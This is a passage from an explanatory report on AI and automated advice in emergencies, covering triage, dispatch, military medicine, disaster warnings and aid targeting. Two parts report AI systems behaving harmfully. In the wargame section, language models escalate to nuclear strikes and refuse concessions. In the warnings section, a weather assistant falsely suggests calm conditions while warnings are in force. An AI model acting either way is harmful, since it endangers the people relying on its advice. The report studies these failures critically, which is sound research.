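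Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. They compared the triage level nurses gave each patient with the care that followed, and estimated that nurses had rated patients as too urgent in 28.9 per cent of visits and not urgent enough in 3.3 per cent, a total error rate of 32.2 per cent. But nurses placed only 66 per cent of the patients who needed critical treatment in the two most urgent levels. They placed some patients whose strokes required clot-dissolving drugs in level IV.

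A third is probably too high an estimate of the nurses' own error rate. They had little time and information, while the benchmark assumes that they could have known all the care that followed. That care also depends on the doctors, and one doctor can use twice as many resources as another. Estimates vary widely with the method. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites an error rate of 14.7 per cent in South Korea and accuracy of around 60 per cent across a group of other studies.

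Whether a machine would be better depends on which errors it makes as well as how many. A machine that rated 10 per cent of patients too high and 6.6 per cent too low would halve the total error rate but miss twice as many urgent cases. The American College of Surgeons has suggested that, for trauma patients, rating 25 to 35 per cent too high is acceptable but rating more than 5 per cent too low is not. Those limits reflect a judgement that treating patients with needless urgency is far better than letting some die waiting.

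In the raw figures, nurses rated 4.0 per cent of Black patients and 3.1 per cent of White patients too low. After Sax and colleagues adjusted for vital signs, other illnesses and many more factors, the risk of being rated too low was still 18.5 per cent higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 41 per cent higher for Black men than for White women. Nurses were also slightly more likely to rate Black patients too high, so their ratings seem to have been less accurate for Black patients in both directions. Researchers cannot tell from the records whether prejudice was the reason. If doctors later undertreated some of the same patients, the benchmark would have counted those patients as less ill than they were, and the true gap could be larger.

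How often nurses rated patients too low varied threefold between hospitals, and both kinds of error were more common outside office hours. Some of the difference between hospitals may reflect differences in their patients, but noise between judges would also produce such variation.

Statistical models have improved on parts of nurses' triage. Sax and colleagues cite an electronic triage system, tested by Levin and colleagues, that was better at distinguishing between patients in the crowded middle level and at identifying those who would need admission. Models by Fenn and colleagues predicted admissions accurately in a prospective evaluation, though as of 2023 nobody had studied them in live use. A simple alert based on prescription records might also help. Nearly 12,000 of the patients whose urgency nurses had rated too low needed concentrated glucose, and more than half of those already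 had a prescription on file for insulin or another diabetes drug that can cause low blood sugar.

Whether a model would narrow the racial gap depends on its training data. A model trained on nurses' past ratings would reproduce the gap in those ratings. Training it on the treatment patients later received would avoid that, but would reproduce any gap in how doctors treated them. Removing race from the data would only partly help, because a patient's address and past use of hospitals can act as substitutes for race.

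A language model that reads the nurse's notes may also be influenced by details such as a patient's homelessness or recent release from prison. Researchers can test for this by keeping the pulse, temperature and symptoms the same and changing only the description of the person. Changing only the name may be too easy a test, since models mostly treated Lukk's funding appeals equally until the stories differed too. A different answer is not always a fault. Homelessness may be a good medical reason to keep someone with pneumonia in hospital, but a patient's race should not change the level when nothing medical has changed.

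### Experts and language models in wargames

International crises are too rare to provide large datasets, so researchers use wargames, in which players act as decision-makers in an invented conflict. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave one wargame to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The players advised the US president on a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. In the second move, the players had to plan a response after a new AI-enabled American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

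The models' choices broadly resembled the experts'. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Teams that began with de-escalatory actions often turned aggressive in the second move, with a probability of 65 per cent for the experts, 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The uncertainty was wide enough that the difference between the experts and GPT-4 may not be real.

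When Lamparth and colleagues included the president's priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 recommended firing at Chinese vessels more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. Yet no model responded significantly differently when the briefing described all the players as strict pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths. Each model wrote the discussion for a whole team of six, and the characters rarely disagreed, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony", so a president who consulted such a team would in effect get only one opinion.

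In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95 per cent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or gestures. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear strikes or beyond in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated an action that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

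Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all its games with a deadline. Because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, an agency that tested such a model only without time pressure could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

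No people played Payne's game, so the results cannot show that the models were more warlike than experts would have been. Players also had to win, and nobody dies in a simulation, so some human players might use nuclear weapons more freely in the game than they would in office.

### Why there is no answer key

Sax and colleagues could look up which patients had needed critical care, but there is no comparable record of what the president should have done about the militia vessels. Lamparth and colleagues deliberately wrote a scenario in which no action, including doing nothing, was best. They also assigned China's reaction at random, regardless of the players' first move, so even within the game a reckless choice could not provoke a worse reaction. Payne's games do have winners, but a leader who gave up territory to prevent a nuclear exchange could lose under the rules and still have made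 the better decision.

Agreement with experts is a poor test of whether a decision is right. Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, where experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. Nuclear crises are too rare for anyone to have had much practice with feedback on their decisions. The choice also depends on a value judgement about how many sailors' lives to risk for a slightly lower chance of war.

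Researchers can score some parts of crisis decision-making. Payne asked each model to predict its opponent's next action on an escalation scale up to 1,000. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Researchers can also check whether a model gives the same advice when they repeat a briefing or change an irrelevant detail. These tests measure prediction and consistency, so a model could pass them all and still recommend a war that most people would consider indefensible.

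Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2021 history by Emery of early American wargames, in which replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons. The suggested explanation is that the computers lacked moral values and empathy. If that is right, feeling helped restrain the human players. Calling their restraint a bias requires arguing that the nuclear strikes were justified, and the wargames provide no evidence for that.

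## How people use, trust and accept automated advice

Most proposals for AI in crisis management leave the final decision to a person. European law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the South Yamhill workflow cannot issue a flood warning until a forecaster approves it. Human review improves decisions only if the person accepts good advice and rejects bad advice, and people can fail at either. Automation bias means following a system's output, or failing to act because it gave no alert, when other available evidence shows the system is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice even when the system performs better than one's own judgement.

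### Students in a flight simulator

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes one of the experiments that established automation bias. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

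The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events. On six others, it gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On the remaining six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these false instructions on average. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

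This probably happened because the joystick took up most of the students' attention and they used the aid as a substitute for looking. Excessive faith in the aid does not explain it, because the students underestimated its reliability. Its instructions were right 94 per cent of the time, and their average guess was 82 per cent.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. They were right on 94 per cent of the events where the aid worked, compared with 82 per cent for the unaided students. By the same totals, they were right on only 47 per cent of the events where it failed, while the unaided students got nearly all of those right, partly because they had no aid to give them false instructions. If these rates held, students would do no better with the aid once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation treats all mistakes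 as equal, though, and an official who misses one flood because the aid gave no warning loses more than she gains from responding promptly to a dozen blocked drains.

### Watching a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known early experiments on algorithm aversion. In one, people used application files to predict how well business students would do on their course, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Before the predictions that counted, they chose whether the bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. About two thirds of those who had not seen the model at work chose the model. Only about a quarter of those who had seen it make practice forecasts, and make mistakes, did so, although it was more accurate than they were.

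The two experiments are compatible because they put people in different situations. Skitka's students were busy with other tasks when each prompt appeared, and obeying it was the easiest thing to do. The forecasters had time to think about a single choice and had recently seen the model make mistakes. An official might therefore reject a flood model at a planning meeting because it once got a forecast badly wrong, but follow its map without checking it during a busy emergency.

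### West Point cadets and the general public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people's background in AI affects how they treat its advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst.

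Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserved. The results broadly followed this pattern, although the people who knew least were only slightly averse to AI. Few of the people who scored highest for knowledge were experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly, so a high knowledge score depended mostly on experience with AI and on how much people had heard or read about it.

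Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course for a tiny amount of extra credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Each person learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by three features of the wings and tail, practised five times with feedback, and then classified ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could keep their answer or switch. The survey described the recommendation's source as either extensively tested or still in testing. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier pictures, in which people could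 check the advice against the visible features.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The 95 per cent intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

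The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the source had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. The public changed their answers about equally often either way. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI in general is more accurate than people, whereas more of the public agreed than disagreed.

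Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including training with AI, explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice. The public scored 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers' adjustment for practice scores partly addresses this, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. A person's background in AI did not predict automation bias in the adjusted analysis, which does not fit well with an explanation based on knowledge of AI. However, that analysis tested for a straight-line relationship and would not have detected a curved one.

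The study also reports algorithm aversion, defined as not following correct advice, in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. These figures are probably much too high. Advice was right about half the time, so they would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are about what one would expect if they had counted every easier picture with AI advice. The totals therefore seem to include trials in which people were already right and the AI agreed with them. If so, the near-identical percentages cannot show whether cadets and the public were equally averse.

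Even the public followed wrong advice far less often than Skitka's students, who followed about two thirds of the false instructions. The aircraft task let people concentrate on one picture at a time, and half of its advice was wrong, whereas the students' aid was nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a flood model may therefore make forecasters less likely to notice its remaining mistakes. The aircraft experiment could not test what happens when a system gives no warning, because people could revise their answers only after receiving advice.

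### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises that someone's heart has stopped can tell the caller how to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency number as people spoke. It estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second and could alert the dispatcher on screen once the estimate passed a threshold.

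The software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms. Across 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 confirmed arrests, the software detected 85.0 per cent of the arrests and the dispatchers detected 77.5 per cent. About 18 per cent of the software's alerts were for real arrests, compared with 56 per cent of the calls that dispatchers classed as arrests.

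Blomberg and colleagues randomly assigned the calls that the software flagged. In half of them, the dispatcher saw the alert on screen, and in the other half the system recorded it but kept it hidden. Of the confirmed cardiac arrests that qualified for analysis, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant. Dispatchers took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest with or without the alert, even though the alert came about 20 seconds before they recognised it.

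The alerts may still have helped. The researchers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5 per cent of the flagged cardiac arrests unaided, so acting on every alert could have added only 9.5 points. The results are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points. The software's advantage was larger across all calls, partly because these included more of the arrests that dispatchers found hard to recognise.

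Still, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests despite receiving an alert. Blomberg and colleagues describe this as a failure to comply and suggest more training. Algorithm aversion may explain it, but dispatchers who had learned that four out of five alerts were false also had reason to doubt them. Whether they should have acted anyway depends on the costs, as under the cost-loss rule. Most people would think an 18 per cent chance of a cardiac arrest justified sending an ambulance, if one was free.

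The researchers calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, and most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die even when help comes quickly. Dispatchers had already sent the full response to nearly two thirds of the false alarms, many of which presumably involved very ill patients, and this limited the number of extra ambulances.

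To avoid relying on dispatchers to follow alerts, a service could let the software send the ambulance while the dispatcher keeps talking to the caller and can cancel it. This would capture only part of the benefit, because the dispatcher would still have to recognise the arrest to coach the caller through chest compressions. It would also not help with the 15 per cent of arrests that the software missed. If dispatchers treated the lack of an alert as reassurance, as the students did with their aid, they might miss arrests that they now recognise. The trial did not test this because it included only calls that had triggered an alert.

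Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 per cent of American emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications staff surveyed wanted to start with routine jobs such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers.

### Matching an algorithm to a medic

A dispatcher can eventually learn whether a cardiac arrest alert was right. In the Moment, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, deals with battlefield triage decisions on which experts disagree and which no later record can prove right or wrong. Its premise is that people will be more willing to hand such decisions to an AI system whose choices reflect their own priorities.

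McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe how it works. Most of them are employed by the programme's contractors, and the results below are their own claims. Medics first work through written scenarios, and the evaluators use their choices to score them on four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far they favour patients who were not to blame for what happened
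- affiliation focus, or how far they favour patients connected with their own unit
- personal safety, or how far they protect themselves when triage is dangerous
- search or stay, or how readily they leave a patient to look for others

Developers then set up a language model to decide as a person with a given set of scores would. Each medic sees the decisions of a closely matched AI, a poorly matched one and an unadjusted baseline, and rates how much they trust each. The evaluators also make medics choose between AIs they could delegate to.

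McVay and colleagues tested this on 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Trust rose with the closeness of the match, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI was matched on one attribute and 0.23 when it was matched on several. These correlations account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Medics who delegated picked the matched AI over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices. That figure leaves out anyone who would rather have kept the decision, so it measures which AI the delegating medics preferred, not how willing medics were to delegate. McVay and colleagues also report that the scores predicted how medics behaved in a virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first, but do not state how accurately.

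Britain ran its own trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement from Britain's defence science laboratory, Dstl, the trials covered merit, affiliation, and patients' expected quality and length of life. Researchers measured each participant's priorities at a desk and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic", which was really an AI matched or mismatched to them, and decided whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it. The announcement gave no results.

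The British participants learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI. This kept any prejudice about machines out of the comparison, which helps to isolate the effect of shared priorities. But it also means the trials cannot show whether medics would delegate to something they know to be an AI, which is the decision an army would be asking them to make.

### Agreement with the medic

A medic's trust in an AI, or the AI's close match to the medic, does not show that a decision is right. Suppose two soldiers have equally serious wounds, only one can go on the helicopter, and only one belongs to the medic's unit. A medic with a strong affiliation focus would send the comrade, and so would an AI matched to that medic. A colleague who ignores affiliation might toss a coin, and an AI matched to her should also ignore it. Each medic could trust their own AI completely, but the stranger's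 chance of a place would still depend on whose scores the software was using. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so the first medic could trust a closely matched AI because it shared his willingness to break the law.

McVay and colleagues describe the decisions as having several right answers, and DARPA's researchers do not claim that agreement proves a decision correct. Matching still has an advantage over using an unadjusted language model, because it lets people measure priorities and set them deliberately rather than discover them after a mass-casualty attack. An unadjusted model's decisions also reflect priorities. Lukk found that language models gave less money to applicants whose hardship seemed to be their own fault, which resembles a high merit focus that nobody chose.

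A matched AI might apply a medic's priorities more consistently than the medic can, as Goldberg's formulas did with clinicians' judgements. But it would repeat the medic's prejudices just as consistently. It would also be a poor source of second opinions, since a medic seldom learns much from advice selected to match their own views.

An army could instead publish one set of priorities and use it in every AI, so that casualties got the same treatment whichever medic they met. But if the contractors are right about trust, medics who disagreed with the official priorities would be somewhat less willing to use the system. Whether medics agree with an AI is a sensible predictor of whether they will use it, but neither set of trials measured the priorities of the casualties, who have at least as much at stake.

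### Public acceptance of machine decisions

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies, which found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected partly because they believed that machines can neither fully think nor feel, and they still objected when the decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice, or presenting it as more expert or more able to feel, showed some promise for making it acceptable, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

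The most important objection is to machine decisions that have good outcomes. If people disliked machine decisions only because they expected more mistakes, better machines would change their minds. But some people seem to hold something like Wilson's view that a person should make and understand life-and-death decisions, whatever the results.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States in 2025, after large language models had become familiar. Each person read about one of four kinds of decision (health insurance premiums, hiring, prison sentences or mortgage rates) and rated how acceptable it would be for employees or an automated system to make it. None of these decisions involved an emergency.

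| Decision | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

People significantly preferred human decisions in every case except insurance. The effect was large for hiring and mortgages but small for prison sentences, where fewer than half of the respondents found even human decisions acceptable. The preference therefore depended on what respondents thought of the people who would otherwise decide, as well as on the stakes. In the case of insurance, most Americans readily believe that an employee might be under pressure to meet a quota.

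Respondents disagreed about sentiment much as the philosophers do. One welcomed automation because "it would take emotions out of the equation". Others worried that employees might be swayed by anger, sympathy or a bad mood. But respondents also valued compassion, and wanted someone who could see that an applicant with a poor record had changed. They praised software for its speed, consistency and ability to find patterns, but feared it would copy past discrimination and leave nobody accountable.

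Bosri and colleagues also asked people to choose between accuracy and fairness in the automated system. Between 68 and 80 per cent preferred the more accurate options, even though these were more biased. The example of bias was a system that favoured brunettes. The researchers chose this mild example so that respondents would not simply give the answer that sounded respectable, but people might have chosen differently if the system had favoured a race.

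These results transfer poorly to a flood. Someone stranded on a roof can't wait a week for a person to read their file, as a mortgage applicant can, and may prefer a quick decision by software to a careful one that comes too late. Respondents wanted a person mainly because people can look beyond the data. That reason also applies to the caller whose father's oxygen is running out, but only if someone has time to listen to the call.

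### Warnings written by AI

Public trust matters for warnings because a warning saves lives only if people act on it. The evidence on whether the public trusts AI less is mixed, partly because researchers have asked different questions.

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who trusted warnings attributed to the government more than those attributed to AI. Trust and the intention to take protective action were higher still when both sources gave the same warning. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the higher warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. This suggests that an AI system could prompt cautious behaviour even in people who do not trust it much. It could also lead people to take unnecessary precautions if it gave the higher warning too often.

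Officials can also send out messages written by AI. In February 2025, researchers at the University of Texas ran Facebook advertisements about preparing for bad weather, some written by people and some by AI. *AI to the rescue?* (Texas Connect, 2025) reports that the AI-written advertisements caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human-written ones made viewers feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, points out that people who feel safe may not bother to prepare. The article gives no figures and does not say whether viewers knew which advertisements AI had written.

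Disclosure may explain much of the disagreement. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages, nobody suspected AI when the text was of professional quality and carried no label. When a label disclosed the AI at the start, readers found the message less credible and retained 17 per cent less of the information. When they learned of it only afterwards, they lost trust in the organisation that had sent it. If an agency labels an evacuation notice, residents might therefore take in less of it. If the agency hides the AI and residents find out, they may trust the next notice less, which matters where floods recur.

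Naming a responsible person might reduce this problem. *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* (Krings, 2025) quotes a researcher on company crises as saying that the public "can't hang responsibility on a machine". Page Center's *Building trust in AI during crises* recommends that a human expert review every AI-written message for accuracy, ethics and empathy. Neither source is about flood warnings, and a reviewer working overnight could approve a fluent but wrong message as easily as the students obeyed a false prompt.

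Some emergency managers already use AI without waiting for such safeguards. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes one in Alabama who published an inaccurate graphic, made by a chatbot, of where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet" of violent wind. Most agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that its use is probably already pervasive in state and local disaster departments. They also understand its appeal, because many officials write warnings in jargon and leave out information the public needs.

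Whether people trust a message is separate from whether they should. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested a weather assistant built on the language model Claude by replaying real American weather alerts. When the assistant could see the official alerts, it never suggested that conditions were calm while a warning was in force. When it could not see them, it did so in 26 of 69 cases. It never explicitly denied that there was an alert, which would at least have given users a claim to check. Instructing it to disclose that it could not see alerts did not help, as it still suggested calm conditions in 31 of 69 cases.

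Even with access to the alerts, the assistant raised some alarm in 87.5 per cent of the cases where there was no alert when it was given a neutral prompt. With the prompt written for actual use, it raised none in these cases. One person labelled all the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences are large. Users would see equally fluent advice in each version, so their general trust or distrust of AI would not help them tell which version was safe.

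### What people say and what they do

Surveys like these can show that many people object to automated decisions, and why. This is useful to a council because people who object may appeal, protest or refuse to cooperate, and their reasons may be good. The surveys cannot show whether people or machines decide better, and they do not reliably predict behaviour. Someone who tells a researcher that no machine should make decisions about lives may still leave the house when a phone alert wakes the family, without asking who or what sent it. The cadets were wary of AI in general, but took its advice more often when they heard that it was well tested.

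A preference for human decisions can also be a value judgement, and the public is entitled to accept somewhat worse outcomes to have a person decide. People can make that choice properly only if they know how much worse the outcomes would be. Most surveys ask whether a human or a machine should decide, without saying how many people each would save. A survey in Copenhagen could ask residents whether they would let software dispatch ambulances by itself if that meant recognising 54 more cardiac arrests and sending 1,519 more ambulances. Some would still say no, and that would be much more informative than knowing that they dislike machines in general.

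## What systems in use have shown

Late in 2020, the government of Togo began paying emergency cash to rural people whom a machine-learning model had identified as poor. The programme, Novissi, had started that April as relief for people who had lost work in COVID-19 lockdowns. Its first phase paid about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, chosen by the occupations listed on the voter roll. For the next phase, the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (its smallest districts). It had enough money for only 29 per cent of the people there, and no register of household incomes to choose them by.

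Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, evaluate the method they helped the government build. One model estimated from satellite images which cantons were poorest. Interviewers then telephoned thousands of subscribers and asked what their households owned. A second model learned how the answers related to phone use, and estimated other subscribers' wealth from their phone records. People registered by dialling in, and the system paid those whose estimated wealth fell below a cut-off. GiveDirectly, a charity that worked on this phase, says more than 138,500 people received money.

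Aiken and colleagues compared methods by their exclusion errors, meaning the share of the poorest 29 per cent whom each method would miss:

| Way of choosing | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
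| Random draw | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Full means test | no data | 37% |

The phone model did better than the two geographic methods the government was considering, though it still missed more than half of the poorest. With a complete social registry, the government could have used an asset index or a means test. In the national simulation, the asset index missed 46 per cent and the means test 37 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the phone model. But Togo had no such registry, and a real means test would probably do worse than the simulated one because its accuracy declines over time.

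The rural figures also use a rough measure of poverty. Interviewers could not measure consumption over the phone, so "poorest" means poorest according to a formula that captures about half of the variation in consumption. Aiken and colleagues trained the phone model on the same formula, which may make the model seem more accurate than it is.

The first-phase rule found fewer of the poorest people than random selection would have, but its purpose was to help people whom the lockdown had stopped from working. Whether to help the poorest or those who have just lost the most is a value judgement, and that choice affects which method looks accurate. Aiken and colleagues suggest that after a natural disaster, a model might instead be used to identify the people whose consumption had fallen furthest.

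Many people were never assessed by the model. In the countryside, 71 per cent of men owned a phone but only 33 per cent of women. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these losses were independent of the model's errors, only about one in seven of the poorest would have received money. The model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but that finding covers only households with phone records.

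### When phone data is worth using

The model goes out of date as phone habits change. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were truly poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which removed most of the advantage over geographic targeting. An agency would therefore need to update such a system before using it in the next epidemic.

Togo used phone data because it had little other data. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, tested the approach in southern Bangladesh, where they could also visit households and ask neighbours. They measured what about 5,000 households consumed and checked how many of the poorest 21 per cent each method identified. A means test identified 52 per cent of them, phone data 32 per cent and meetings of neighbours 26 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a random draw.

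The neighbours were more likely than the other methods to choose widows and widowers. They may have known about hardships that a consumption survey misses, or thought that widowhood itself deserved help. Scoring their choices against consumption counts them as mistakes in either case.

A means test requires a visit to every household, while screening one more household by phone data costs almost nothing, so phone data is the better choice when a programme has little money per household. In Bangladesh, where a visit cost only 1.25 dollars, phone data was preferable for budgets below 4 dollars per household. At a more typical 4 dollars a visit, it was preferable for budgets up to 15 dollars per household, or up to 51 dollars using Togo's data. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone data would be the best method for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes.

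Those break-even points depend on how much more a dollar is worth to a poor household than to a richer one. The formula used gives an extra dollar eight times the weight if it goes to a household that consumes half as much. A government that cared less about the very poorest would get different break-even points from the same data.

Combining data sources may help in some places. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* tested the approach on an Afghan programme for the ultra-poor. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, phone data scored 0.68 and household assets 0.73, according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026). Phone and survey data together scored 0.78. In Bangladesh, adding phone data to the means test brought no improvement.

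### Money released by a forecast

A flood forecast can release aid in much the same way as it closes the barrier at Rotterdam. Donors and aid agencies agree beforehand on a trigger, a plan for the money and a source of funds. As with the cost-loss rule, people make the difficult choice when they set the trigger. When the forecast crosses it, the agency pays. Nobody has to assess the damage, launch an appeal or persuade a minister first, and donors have nothing left to negotiate.

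*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a scheme that the World Food Programme ran on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. The scheme had two triggers. The first required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. It was met on 4 July, and staff began telephoning households to verify their details. The second required a forecast, five days ahead, that the river would rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level. It was met on 11 July, and cash payments began on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak. After the previous year's severe flood, cash from the same United Nations fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

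Each household received enough money for about two weeks of food. Three months later, children in those households were 5 per cent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7 per cent higher life satisfaction. Recipients were also more likely to have moved people and livestock out of the flood's path.

The comparison group consisted of households on the same lists that had no working account with the one mobile-money company the agency used. They resembled the recipients in most of the ways that Pople and colleagues could check, but assignment was not random, and households that keep an account active may also be better organised in other ways. The trigger removed the delay in deciding, but many families still missed out because of the account rule. The agency had aimed to reach 40,000 households and paid 23,434.

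Pople and colleagues compared early cash with no cash, so their results cannot show how much the timing mattered. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that isolates the effect of timing. In 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh, households received the same amount either within days of the flood peak or, in the main comparison group, a month or more later. Before the later payments went out, the early group scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of diet, reported less anxiety and depression, and was more satisfied with life. These differences disappeared once both groups had been paid.

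The measured benefit of paying early was therefore several weeks with less hunger and distress, with no lasting gain in savings or assets. That is worthwhile, especially if paying early costs no more. Early cash can do more where people still have assets they can protect. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end* describes Mongolian herders who used 236 dollars and a veterinary kit to keep animals alive through an extreme winter. Money in the spring would have come too late to save those animals.

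The trial did not test what happens when the forecast is wrong. Christian and colleagues chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, whereas agencies giving ordinary aid can look for the people the water reached. But a false trigger does less harm for cash aid than for an evacuation, because the money still goes to poor families. An agency can reasonably set a lower threshold for sending cash than for ordering an evacuation.

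### Malawi's drought payout

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, helps governments insure themselves against drought. Its software uses satellite rainfall data to work out whether a typical crop got enough water, estimates how many people a shortfall would affect and converts that number into a cost. If the cost passes an agreed level, the insurer pays without visiting any fields. Malawi paid 4.7 million dollars for a policy covering the 2015–16 season, which would pay out if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected.

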